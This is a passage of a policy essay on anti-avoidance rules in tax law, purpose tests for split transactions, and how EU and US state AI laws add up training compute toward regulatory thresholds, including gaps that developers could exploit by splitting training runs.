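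HMRC's unbroken record before the GAAR Advisory Panel may have ended since. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions an opinion about repaying a shareholder's loan that deals with when arrangements may not be abusive. The total number of opinions is also uncertain, because HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) says it publishes an opinion only if it can conceal the taxpayer's identity. The panel still reviews pay schemes. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) describes one that used dual payments, which the panel again considered unreasonable.

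### The European and treaty rules

Article 6 of EU Directive 2016/1164 requires every member state to have a general anti-avoidance rule for corporate tax. Authorities must ignore arrangements that are not genuine, meaning they lack valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Member states had to apply the rule from January 2019.

Tax treaties reduce the tax that two countries would otherwise both charge, and companies sometimes set up an entity in a country only to use its treaties. Under the principal purpose test, a country can refuse a treaty benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement, unless the benefit fits the aim of the treaty. Many countries added the test to their existing treaties by signing a single multilateral agreement, which took effect in July 2018.

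### Canada's enforcement figures

Canada publishes the fullest figures. According to the Government of Canada, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) considered the GAAR in about 1,600 audit cases between 1988 and March 2021. It applied the rule in more than 1,300 of them, about half the time as a fallback in case another argument failed. In fiscal years 2016 to 2021, the CRA assessed $4.1 billion in tax using the rule. Nobody knows how much of this it collected, because the CRA does not track revenue by the provision behind an assessment, as it told a senator in its *Follow-up to the appearance by the Department of Finance* (2024).

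A committee of officials from the agency and the finance and justice departments considers new kinds of cases before the agency relies on the GAAR. It approved 897 of 1,163 referrals up to September 2013. A government audit quoted in International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule* could not confirm the approval rate for 2012 because a third of the committee's decisions in the audited period had not been put in writing.

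Few disputes reach a court. Goodmans' *Is Sham A Successful Argument For The Crown?* (2025) identified 82 cases since 1988 in which the GAAR was an issue, or about one for every 16 times the agency applied it.

The results have moved in the government's favour. By June 2013 each side had won 26 cases, according to an agency presentation reported by the Knowledge Bureau (2013). The government had won 18 and lost 13 since *Canada Trustco*, so it had won eight and lost 13 before then. Osler's *Current assessing trends*, written by tax lawyers, compares cases before and after an appeal court's decision in *Oxford Properties* (2018). Taxpayers won slightly more than half of the earlier cases. The agency has since won 63% in the Tax Court and 86% in the Federal Court of Appeal.

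### Why win rates mislead

The agency attributes its improvement after *Canada Trustco* to a better understanding of the rule, but it could equally have become more selective about which cases it took to court. Both sides can save the cost of a trial by settling when the result is clear, so the cases that reach a judge tend to be the doubtful ones. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed in 1984 that, if both sides have the same amount at stake and similar information, each should win about half of the trials, whether the law is strict or lenient. Their model would therefore predict an even record, such as the 26 wins each here, under almost any rule.

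The government has more at stake than the taxpayer in a GAAR dispute. If it loses, it may be unable to challenge everyone else with the same scheme, while the taxpayer risks only one year's tax benefit. The government therefore has a reason to settle weak cases quietly and take only strong ones to court, which would raise its win rate without making the rule more effective.

Court records also omit the schemes that people abandoned. Imagine two countries in which advisers each design 100 abusive schemes, and the tax authority detects one in five of those that go ahead:

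| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes abandoned for fear of the GAAR | 60 | 0 |
| Schemes that go ahead | 40 | 100 |
| Detected | 8 | 20 |
| Taxpayer gives in without a trial | 4 | 16 |
| Government wins in court | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Schemes stopped altogether | 66 | 19 |

Country B has the better record in court, but its rule is much worse. The HMRC panel's opinions are weak evidence for the same reason, because HMRC chooses which schemes to refer and has mostly referred near-copies of ones that had already failed.

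Some direct evidence suggests that deterrence works on cautious people and fails on others. The Government of Canada says the GAAR stops many aggressive tax plans from going forward. But the Canada Revenue Agency still finds arrangements that achieve the same results as ones the courts have struck down. The taxpayers involved know they would lose if the agency caught them, and are counting on not being caught. This is good evidence that a clear legal defeat does not deter everyone, although the agency was arguing for a penalty at the time.

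### Studies across countries

A better way to measure deterrence is to see whether companies pay more tax after their country adopts a GAAR. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) did this for many countries, comparing changes at companies affected by a new or strengthened GAAR with changes elsewhere over the same period. It found that tax avoidance fell significantly, especially among companies that had avoided the most tax beforehand and in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof.

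An early draft, *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2020), estimates the size of the effect, though with a simpler statistical method. Using company accounts from 1998 to 2017, Cowx and Kerr measured each profitable company's reported tax as a share of its profit before tax. A GAAR was associated with a rise of at least two percentage points in that share, so a company with $100 million in profit would report at least $2 million more tax. They detected no effect among companies that had avoided less tax than was typical in their country.

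One would expect that pattern if the rule itself were responsible, since ordinary companies have little to fear from it. The draft's figures for whole countries are harder to believe. The draft associates a GAAR with extra corporate tax revenue of 0.6% to 0.7% of national income, or about a fifth of what a typical rich country collects from companies. Governments often adopt a GAAR as part of a wider campaign against avoidance. Cowx and Kerr controlled for several other anti-avoidance rules, but could not easily do so for more auditors or greater political pressure.

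*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China's GAAR began in January 2008. But the same law cut the standard corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% on the same day, which by itself gave companies less reason to avoid tax.

A GAAR may also add little where many other rules exist. In their draft, Cowx and Kerr found that GAARs had a bigger effect in countries with weak enforcement. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, in *More Is Not Always Better*, conclude that the EU's anti-avoidance measures since 2015 have raised limited extra revenue compared with the complexity and compliance costs they created. But they assess the measures together, and the GAAR is only one of them.

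Taken together, the studies make it likely that GAARs reduce avoidance by the most aggressive companies. They leave the size of the reduction uncertain.

### The rule-of-law objection

People can obey the law only if they can find out what it requires. Under a GAAR, someone can follow every word of a statute and learn years later, from a judge, that they owe tax anyway. Critics also object that GAARs transfer part of the power to tax from the legislature to officials. Poland's constitutional court struck down the country's first GAAR in May 2004, less than a year and a half after it took effect.

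Supporters acknowledge that GAARs create uncertainty. Lindsay Gwyer, a Canadian finance official, told the Senate in 2024 that this is unavoidable because a GAAR applies only to people who have technically complied with the rules. She saw the uncertainty as a tradeoff for a system in which those who should pay tax do pay it. Courts try to limit the uncertainty by requiring clear abuse, as in Canada, or by giving the taxpayer the benefit of reasonable disagreement, as in the UK.

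Outside panels are another safeguard. The British panel includes no HMRC officials. It gives opinions on cases, and HMRC's guidance on the rule needs its approval. Canada's committee consists of officials, and Lexpert reports that taxpayers may not attend its meetings, although they can talk to the agency's members beforehand. The committee may keep the agency's decisions consistent, but a taxpayer has little reason to think it independent.

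Taxpayers in Canada and Australia can ask for a ruling before they act, and the ruling binds the tax authority if they have described the plan accurately. HMRC offers no such ruling for the UK's GAAR. Advance rulings help honest businesses, but they also let advisers submit version after version of a scheme until they find the limit. A regulator of AI training could manage this more easily than a tax authority, because it would deal with a few developers instead of millions of taxpayers.

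Published guidance costs less than individual rulings and reaches everyone. HMRC's guidance gives many examples of ordinary planning that the rule doesn't apply to, and the exception to Canada's new penalty gives people a reason to follow what the authorities have published. People most need guidance on unfamiliar arrangements, but it is least useful for those. Tax Adviser complains that the profession has learned little from the British panel's opinions, because nearly all of them concern the same kind of pay scheme.

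## Purpose, effect and what can be proved

Legislatures have moved in both directions on purpose. The UK dropped it from its VAT rule in 1997 because officials found it too hard to prove, while Canada made its purpose test easier for the government to meet in 2024. The case for making aggregation depend on purpose rests on three claims:

1. Any fixed rule leaves a gap just outside it.
2. People who exploit the gap have a different purpose from others who happen to fall into it.
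3. Officials and courts can prove that purpose without too many mistakes.

If all three are true, a law can reach the people who exploit the gap and leave everyone else alone.

Suppose shops must report any customer who buys more than 100 kg of a certain fertiliser within 30 days, because people can use it to make explosives. Two growers, Ana and Ben, each need 180 kg this spring. Each plans from the start to buy it in two lots, and buys 90 kg on 1 March and another 90 kg on 5 April. Ana does this because she can't afford the second lot until a customer pays her in April. Ben has the money but doesn't want the shop to report him.

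### The gap outside a fixed rule

The shop reports neither grower, because the purchases are 35 days apart. If the drafters lengthened the period to 60 days, Ben could wait 61 days. Rules based on ownership or family connection have gaps too, since Ben could have a friend make the purchase.

But a gap matters only if people can use it without much difficulty. Ben loses little by waiting five weeks. If the period were 12 months, he would have to leave half his crop without fertiliser this year, and he would probably accept the report instead. A wide enough fixed rule can therefore stop most splitting without any inquiry into purpose.

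A wider rule has the drawback of also covering Ana. If there are 500 growers like her and each report costs $5, their reports would cost $2,500 a year in total, probably less than a single trial about Ben's purpose. If everyone above the threshold instead had to install a $10,000 security system, those growers would pay $5 million, and a purpose test would look much more attractive.

Legal scholars discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. Drafters settle the content of a rule, such as "100 kg in 30 days", in advance, whereas courts settle the content of a standard, such as "purchases that really belong together", when they apply it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because the drafters have to work out the answers beforehand, but standards usually cost more to use, because people have to predict what a court will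 decide and the court then has to decide it. If a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard but saves $1,000 in legal advice each time someone uses it, it pays for itself after 2,000 uses. Rules therefore suit common situations and standards suit rare ones. A law that binds only a handful of AI developers may never be used often enough to justify the cost of writing a detailed rule.

The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that drafters cannot simply ignore rare transactions, as they would like to, because a rule that taxes a rare transaction too lightly soon makes it common. They then have to write ever more detailed rules for deals that hardly anyone would otherwise make. An anti-abuse standard lets them keep the main rules simple, and courts may seldom need to apply it once people know that avoidance schemes will fail.

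Weisbach (2002) also argues, in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, that a stricter doctrine can reduce waste. Suppose a taxpayer pays advisers $90 to save $100 in tax. The taxpayer gains $10 and the government loses $100, so the country has spent $90 worth of skilled work on moving money around. A stricter doctrine makes taxable income less responsive to tax rates, so the government can raise the same revenue with less of this waste.

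In *Economics and Economic Substance*, O'Reilly disputes the economic case for the doctrine that denies tax benefits to deals without economic substance. O'Reilly argues that a deal that is profitable only after tax isn't necessarily a poor use of resources, and that economic analysis does not suggest that striking down such deals makes taxation less wasteful.

If people simply pay the tax after a court blocks the cheap scheme, the doctrine has reduced waste. But Weisbach accepts that no doctrine identifies avoidance perfectly, so people also change their behaviour to stay outside it. Ben, for instance, could lock his money in a savings account until April and then give the same explanation as Ana. If many people respond like that, a purpose test makes splitting more expensive without stopping it.

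### Identical splits, different reasons

Ana's and Ben's purchases look the same in the shop's records, and only their reasons differ. The authorities wanted to know who was buying large amounts of a dangerous material, and Ana's 180 kg is as dangerous as Ben's, even though purpose seems to identify the people exploiting the gap. Someone who avoids a report may be more likely to have something to hide, although plenty of people just dislike being reported.

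Purpose is therefore a better guide to who should be punished than to who should have to report. If a reporting duty is meant to reveal a quantity, the reasons for dividing that quantity are mostly irrelevant. But if the state wants to fine or imprison someone, it matters a great deal that Ben meant to avoid the report and Ana did not.

One line of argument holds that even Ben may deserve no blame. The Boston Fed's *The Good, the Bad, and the Legally Permissible* (1999) describes a puzzle from a book by the law professor Leo Katz. A shoemaker wants to give his son $1,000 a year and deduct it, but gifts aren't deductible. His lawyer suggests giving the son $10,000 and then borrowing it back. At 10% interest, the shoemaker would pay his son $1,000 a year, which he could deduct as a business expense.

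Katz, in *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996), is more sympathetic to this kind of conduct than people who would call it a trick. As the Kirkus review of the book explains, he uses the word "avoision" for conduct between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion, and argues that law and morality care about how people reach a result as well as what the result is. Most people think, for example, that it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out, even if the person drowns either way. If the route matters morally, someone who takes a permitted route to a forbidden result has not necessarily cheated.

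Katz's argument is stronger for the shoemaker than for Ben. Giving and lending are different acts with different legal consequences, and the son could in principle refuse to lend the money back. Buying 180 kg in two lots is hardly a different kind of act from buying it in one, and a quantity limit restricts the result. Ben's best reply would be that the drafters deliberately chose 30 days to leave small regular buyers alone, and that he is now such a buyer.

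Freedman (2004), in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, describes a real case in which purpose failed to identify abuse. The British government offered companies tax advantages unavailable to unincorporated businesses, and many small traders formed companies to save tax, often on their accountants' advice. The government complained that it had meant to encourage entrepreneurs and that others were taking advantage. But the legislation did not limit the benefit to entrepreneurs, and Freedman thinks no objective test could have picked them out. The traders acted to save tax, but they did what the law encouraged. A purpose test therefore works only with a view of what the threshold or tax break was for, which is why most GAARs also require abuse.

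### Evading a duty that never applied

Carla, a third grower, buys 180 kg of garden lime in two lots of 90 kg. She wrongly believes that shops have to report large purchases of lime, and she wants to avoid the report. Her purpose is the same as Ben's, and she is just as willing to evade the law.

Carla's split changed nothing, because the shop would not have reported a single purchase of 180 kg either. There are no reportable purchases for a fixed rule to add up and no benefit for a GAAR to cancel. Criminal law generally does not punish people for trying to break a law that does not exist. It may treat a mistake about facts differently. If Carla had asked for the regulated fertiliser and the shop had given her lime by accident, she might be guilty of an attempt.

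A ban based on purpose still needs a way to decide whether the pieces together would have crossed a real threshold. American courts recognized this in structuring cases when they required each count to include transactions that together exceed $10,000.

### Several purposes at once

People often act for more than one reason, so statutes specify how important the forbidden reason must be for the rule to apply. Suppose Ben's most important reason is to spread the cost, but avoiding the report is almost as important to him.

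- A **sole purpose** test does not cover him, because he has another reason. It is the easiest test to escape.
- A **main**, **primary** or **dominant purpose** test does not cover him either, because spreading the cost matters more to him.
- A **one of the main purposes** test does cover him, because avoiding the report is an important reason even though it isn't the most important.

All of these differ from asking whether the threshold made a difference. Suppose a second trip to the shop costs Ben $30 in time and fuel. Spreading the cost is worth $20 to him and avoiding the report is worth $15. Neither reason is enough alone, but together they are worth $35, so he makes the trip. Avoiding the report is not his main purpose, but without that reason he would have bought everything at once.

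Now suppose spreading the cost is worth $40 to Ben and avoiding the report $35. Avoidance is clearly one of his main purposes, so the looser test covers him, even though he would have made two trips without the reporting rule. It also covers Ben in the first version of the example, where a main purpose test would miss him. A legislature that lowers the required degree of purpose therefore catches more real avoidance, but also catches some people who would have acted the same way regardless.

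Courts can also disagree about how to describe a purpose. In the *Barclays Mercantile* case, which Freedman discusses, a finance company in the Barclays group bought a gas pipeline from the Irish Gas Board and leased it back. The Gas Board had to deposit the money as security for the rent. A tax tribunal and a High Court judge refused the company's claim for tax allowances on the purchase. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, reasoning that the payment had a business purpose, to acquire the pipeline, even if the company wanted the pipeline only for the allowances. The House of Lords also ruled for the company in November 2004. The facts were the same in every court, but the purpose sounds more commercial when it is described as buying a pipeline than as obtaining an allowance.

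### Subjective and objective purpose

A test of purpose can be subjective, based on what the person actually had in mind, or objective, based on the aim a reasonable observer would infer from the circumstances. Australian courts apply an objective test by working through a list of factors in the statute.

In practice the evidence for the two tests overlaps, because courts usually infer even subjective purpose from conduct. The tests give different results when what someone intended differs from what their conduct suggests. Suppose the shop's manager, who dislikes filling in reports, tells a customer to come back for the second lot after 31 days, and the customer does so without asking why. The customer has no purpose of avoiding anything, so the purchases aren't avoidance under a subjective test. They may still count as avoidance under an objective test, because the 31-day gap has no other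 explanation. That is unfair if the result is a fine, but reasonable if the shop only has to file the report.

An objective test is particularly useful when applied to companies. One employee may propose a split to avoid a duty, a second may approve it to save money, and the directors may never discuss it. Under a subjective test, a court has to decide whose intentions count as the company's. An objective test avoids that question and gives people less reason to keep the real purpose out of emails.

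American tax courts have been reluctant to admit how much they rely on purpose. *The Intent to Avoid Tax*, a law review article, notes that since *Gregory* the courts have often said they are not concerned with whether a taxpayer wanted to avoid tax, while applying tests of business purpose, linked steps and sham transactions. Some of those tests are hard to apply without asking what the taxpayer wanted.

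Lists of objective factors can lead courts to decide similar cases differently. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, criticises tests that weigh many facts about the taxpayer but ignore the statute the taxpayer used. Under such tests, some judges consider the statute anyway and others don't. Choi would treat anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut. For the fertiliser rule, a court might presume that closely linked purchases count as one, unless the statute showed that the legislature wanted to exempt people who buy in small lots.

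### Innocent patterns that look guilty

Suppose 1,100 growers buy fertiliser in two lots, and 100 of them do it to avoid the report. An inspector judges each grower from the dates and amounts, and is right about 90% of the avoiders and 90% of the innocent growers. The inspector accuses 90 avoiders and 100 innocent growers, so more than half of the accused are innocent.

A more cautious inspector might identify only 60 of the avoiders but wrongly accuse only 1% of the others. Of the 70 people accused, 60 (86%) would be avoiders, but another 40 avoiders would escape. No pattern test can avoid this tradeoff when innocent people outnumber avoiders and behave in much the same way. The Inspector General's audit of cash seizures suggests that the problem occurs in practice, since 38% of the owners interviewed did not confirm what agents had inferred from their deposits.

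Better evidence helps more than a better reading of the pattern. Ana can produce her bank statements and the customer's invoice. An assistant may remember Ben asking how much he could buy without a report. The judges in *Barclays Mercantile* disagreed even with all the documents in front of them, but it was a hard case, and hard cases are the ones that reach higher courts. *Corporate Shams* is more hopeful, finding that a century of American tax decisions does show where planning turns into abuse.

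Officials can often prove purpose when someone has left emails that show it or made choices that have no other explanation, but it is hard to prove from a pattern that many innocent people share.

### Burden of proof and the severity of the sanction

How many mistakes are tolerable depends on what happens to the person. Let F be the harm of acting against an innocent person and M the harm of letting an avoider go. Officials should act only if the probability that the person is an avoider is greater than:

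F / (F + M)

If wrongly imprisoning someone is nine times as bad as letting an avoider escape, the required probability is 90%, and neither inspector's evidence would be enough. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as American civil cases roughly assume, the required probability is 50%, and only the cautious inspector's evidence would be enough.

The probability of avoidance needed to justify requiring a report is far lower. If missing an avoider is 19 times as bad as filing an unnecessary form, officials should require the form whenever the probability is above 5%. Anyone who buys in two lots has a 9% chance of being an avoider (100 out of 1,100), so the shop might as well report them all, as a wider fixed rule would require.

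A legislature can also decide who has to produce the evidence. It can require Ana to show that she had a good reason, which is easier than having officials find out, because she has the records. This hurts honest people who kept no records. In US criminal cases, the government can't shift the burden this way, because the Constitution requires it to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

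Freedman thinks criminal penalties need precise rules, and she would accept such rules even if they miss some wrongdoing. People who may go to prison need to know whether they are breaking the law, and officials should not have a free hand in choosing whom to prosecute. For tax avoidance that leads only to a bill for the tax, she thinks that "certainty is the wrong test" and that some vagueness at the edges is useful, because detailed rules otherwise show people how to get round them. She is less comfortable with New Zealand's financial penalties for taking an "abusive tax position", because they attach a punishment to a vague idea. The same concern applies to the American penalty for transactions without economic substance, which has no good-faith defence.

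Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, would have criminal law identify evaders by their state of mind, as some of its good-faith doctrines already do. Buell thinks it too simple to assume that criminal law must use narrow bans and tolerate evasion. Tolerating evasion is a mistake if much of the harmful activity moves to the edge of the rule. Repeatedly rewriting narrow rules takes a lot of resources, and the law may always lag behind the evasion. Broad standards give officials too much discretion and punish some people who don't deserve it.

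The cash structuring ban works much like this. Ben could hardly say such a ban surprised him, since he knew what he was avoiding. Buell therefore has a good answer to the worry about fair warning. But the approach protects Ana less than it appears to, because she can face an investigation, and perhaps lose her money for a time, before anyone establishes her state of mind. Requiring prosecutors to also prove that people knew splitting was illegal, as *Ratzlaf* briefly did, would protect her better but make Ben harder to convict.

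### Disclosure and advance rulings

Purpose is easier to judge when people have to disclose what they are doing, which is partly why Freedman favoured stronger disclosure rules for tax schemes. A jury can treat the breach of a clear duty to disclose as evidence of dishonesty, and it is hard to accuse people of fraud if they have told the authorities everything. The people most likely to be avoiding the rules also have the most to lose by disclosing early, since the government may respond by changing the law.

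Freedman criticised the UK's 2004 disclosure rules for using the vocabulary of avoidance. The rules applied only if a tax advantage was the main benefit, or one of the main benefits, of an arrangement. This test was meant to spare officials from receiving too many disclosures, but it gave people on the fringes of the tax planning industry something to argue about. A disclosure duty is more useful if it depends on facts that are hard to dispute, such as two large purchases within a year.

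Advance rulings go further by settling the question before anyone acts. If Ana could describe her two purchases to the authorities in February and get a binding answer, she would have little to fear from even a vague purpose test. In 1997 the Tax Law Review Committee, a British expert group, proposed a general anti-avoidance rule with a system of advance clearances. The tax authority was sceptical about clearances, and its own version in 1998 also changed other parts of the proposal. The committee could not support that version, tax professionals responded badly, and the government dropped the idea. In *Designing a general anti-abuse rule*, written after the UK had adopted its present rule, Freedman (2014) still considers such rules essential but stresses careful drafting and protections for taxpayers.

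A ruling is reliable only if the facts it is based on are true. The authorities can't check in February whether Ana is telling the truth about her reasons, so a sensible ruling would depend on whether the customer pays her in April, which they can check later. If Ben obtained the same ruling by inventing a customer, officials could prove the lie much more easily than they could prove his purpose. Rulings also have to be quick, because someone who plants in March can't use an answer that arrives in June.

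### What each approach requires

The four approaches give different answers for Ana and Ben, assuming that each could apply to a reporting duty.

| Approach | Purpose required | Other facts required | Who has to prove it | Result for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose ban, as in US cash law | To prevent a report | Knowledge of the reporting duty, and pieces that together exceed the threshold | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | Covers Ben only |
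| Fixed rule | None | Pieces within the stated period, ownership or connection | Whoever applies the rule, from records | Covers neither at 30 days and both at 60 |
| Step test (the American end result version) | An intention from the outset to take the later steps, for any reason | Steps that form parts of one plan | Often the taxpayer, who must show that the tax authority is wrong | Covers both |
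| GAAR | To obtain the benefit, as the sole, main or one of the main purposes | A benefit and, in most countries, abuse | Varies by country, though the government often has to show abuse | Probably covers Ben only |

The step test covers Ana because she always intended to make the second purchase, and it doesn't matter that she split the order for lack of money.

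## How AI rules count training compute today

The AI rules written so far mostly work like the shop's fertiliser rule. They add up compute according to which model it trained and who trained it, regardless of why a developer divided the work. But they differ in what they count, and some leave gaps that a developer could use.

### The EU's cumulative count

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks). Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to belong to this group if its "cumulative amount of computation used for training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

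The word "cumulative" makes this an aggregation rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes the Act's fuller wording, which covers work that takes place "prior to deployment" and is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Fine-tuning counts, as do the main pre-training run and the production of synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

"Intended" here refers to the purpose of the computation, not the purpose of splitting it, so a developer who splits a run to escape the Act has the same total as one who splits it for convenience. Computation used only to test a finished model for dangerous behaviour presumably doesn't count, because it isn't meant to make the model more capable.

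Suppose a developer trains a model in four stages of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. The total, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the EU threshold. But the developer could release the model after the first stage and argue that the other three don't count because they did not take place "prior to deployment".

The Commission largely closed this gap in guidelines it published in July 2025. It considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and that any later development by the provider or on its behalf concerns the same model, even after the model is on the market. The guidelines set no time limit, so waiting a year between stages would not start a new count. They aren't legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

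The guidelines are more lenient when a different company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This keeps the many businesses that fine-tune someone else's model for their own use from being treated as providers.

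It also leaves a gap for a chain of companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and three others improve it in turn, each adding just under a third of the compute used so far. The total rises to about 6.7, then 8.9, then 11.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is over the threshold, but none of the three later companies has crossed the one-third line. The Commission could still decide that one of the changes was significant, because the fraction is only an indication. And if the first company had arranged the chain, the others would be acting on its behalf.

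Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. Providers therefore gain less by splitting a training run, because the Commission can examine the finished model. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in that category.

### Measuring and checking the total

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to count training compute. It recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a deployed model, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. The developer would have to justify leaving a stage out, rather than the regulator having to justify including it. The recommendations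 are the researchers' own and do not bind the Commission.

They describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware and the other from the model:

- **Hardware:** number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time
- **Parameters:** roughly 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (short pieces of text) in training

The 6 is a standard approximation for language models. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the model.

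Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The second method gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed for 87 days, the first method also gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who had both sets of figures could compare the results and ask the developer about any wide difference. Compute is harder to estimate for models with complex architectures, such as those that use only some of their parameters for each token.

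A match between the two figures confirms only the run that the developer declared. A developer who accurately reports the first of four stages and omits the rest would pass the comparison. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem and consider addressing it through whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters.

They also suggest that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, before the computation starts. This works for one large run, but a developer who really does decide on each stage separately will not know at the first commitment that the total will exceed the threshold.

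Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the word "cumulative" needs more explanation for techniques such as distillation and merging several models into one. They add that companies now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. This difficulty is the weak point of any rule that counts compute by model. Such a rule has no fixed counting period to dispute, but people can still dispute whether the fourth stage of training produced the same model as the first.

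### The revoked order and the vetoed bill

The United States set the first working compute threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also covered large computing clusters, defined as machines in a single data centre joined by very fast connections and able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second.

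The order had no clause on later fine-tuning, related companies or work done in stages. The cluster definition applied only to machines in one data centre, so a company could have stayed outside it by splitting its chips between two sites. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature passed a more detailed rule in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a distinct covered model. A covered model fine-tuned with less compute counted as a "derivative" of the original.

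This rule determined when a model became a new one, much like the EU's one-third test. It would have done little about splitting, because it applied only to models already over the main threshold. A developer whose first training stage used 3 × 10^25 operations would have had no covered model to fine-tune.

### State laws in force and enacted

California's later law, Senate Bill 53, has applied since January 2026 and expressly adds training stages together. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) The developer with four stages of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore reaches 1.2 × 10^26 and has a frontier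 model, regardless of why it trained in stages or how long they took.

The law is less clear about whose compute counts. A company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If four unconnected companies run one stage each, none has used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. On a literal reading, the finished model may be a frontier model with no frontier developer. The same wording keeps a start-up from counting as a frontier developer when it makes small changes to somebody else's very large model, which is a good reason for having it.

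Under Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The compute clause doesn't mention affiliates, so a group could assign each training stage to a different subsidiary and argue that no single company had crossed the compute threshold. A court might well decide that the parent had trained the model through its subsidiaries, but the drafters could have settled the point by repeating the wording on affiliates that they used elsewhere in the same section.

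In the California law, the phrase "intends to use" covers a company that has started a training run and plans to take it past 10^26 operations, even before it reaches that total. The phrase is not a purpose test, despite its wording. By counting planned compute, it resembles the American end result test for planned tax steps, but the California law can also add up stages that nobody planned together, once the total is high enough.

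New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a model trained with far less compute, so coverage depended on a model's origin as well as its compute. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

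Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's Senate Bill 53 inspired both the New York and Illinois frameworks. It lists which companies these policies should cover as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing its law.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers. The vetoed bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply the compute. A cloud provider may be able to see that one customer has run several large jobs in a row, but under the laws that passed, the developer adds up the compute.

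Two proposals would change who has to comply. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would add a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer and restrict state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In California, a report that the governor released in November 2026 instead recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions no compute threshold for those standards. Without one, companies would gain nothing by splitting their training compute.

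### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported Senate Bill 53 in 2025. It called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower line. The framework would cover developers that meet two conditions:

- they develop models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP, and
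- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and the revenue figure would rise with inflation. The cash reporting threshold has no such review and does not rise with inflation.

The scope provisions do not define training FLOP, and they do not mention affiliates, stages or fine-tuning. If a law used the same wording without adding definitions, the four-stage developer could argue again that each stage was a separate model. A group could also divide its AI revenue between two companies to stay below the revenue threshold. A framework can leave such details to legislation, but the 10^25 figure needs a counting rule before anyone can apply it.

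In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the June framework (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthropic soon promised changes because safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

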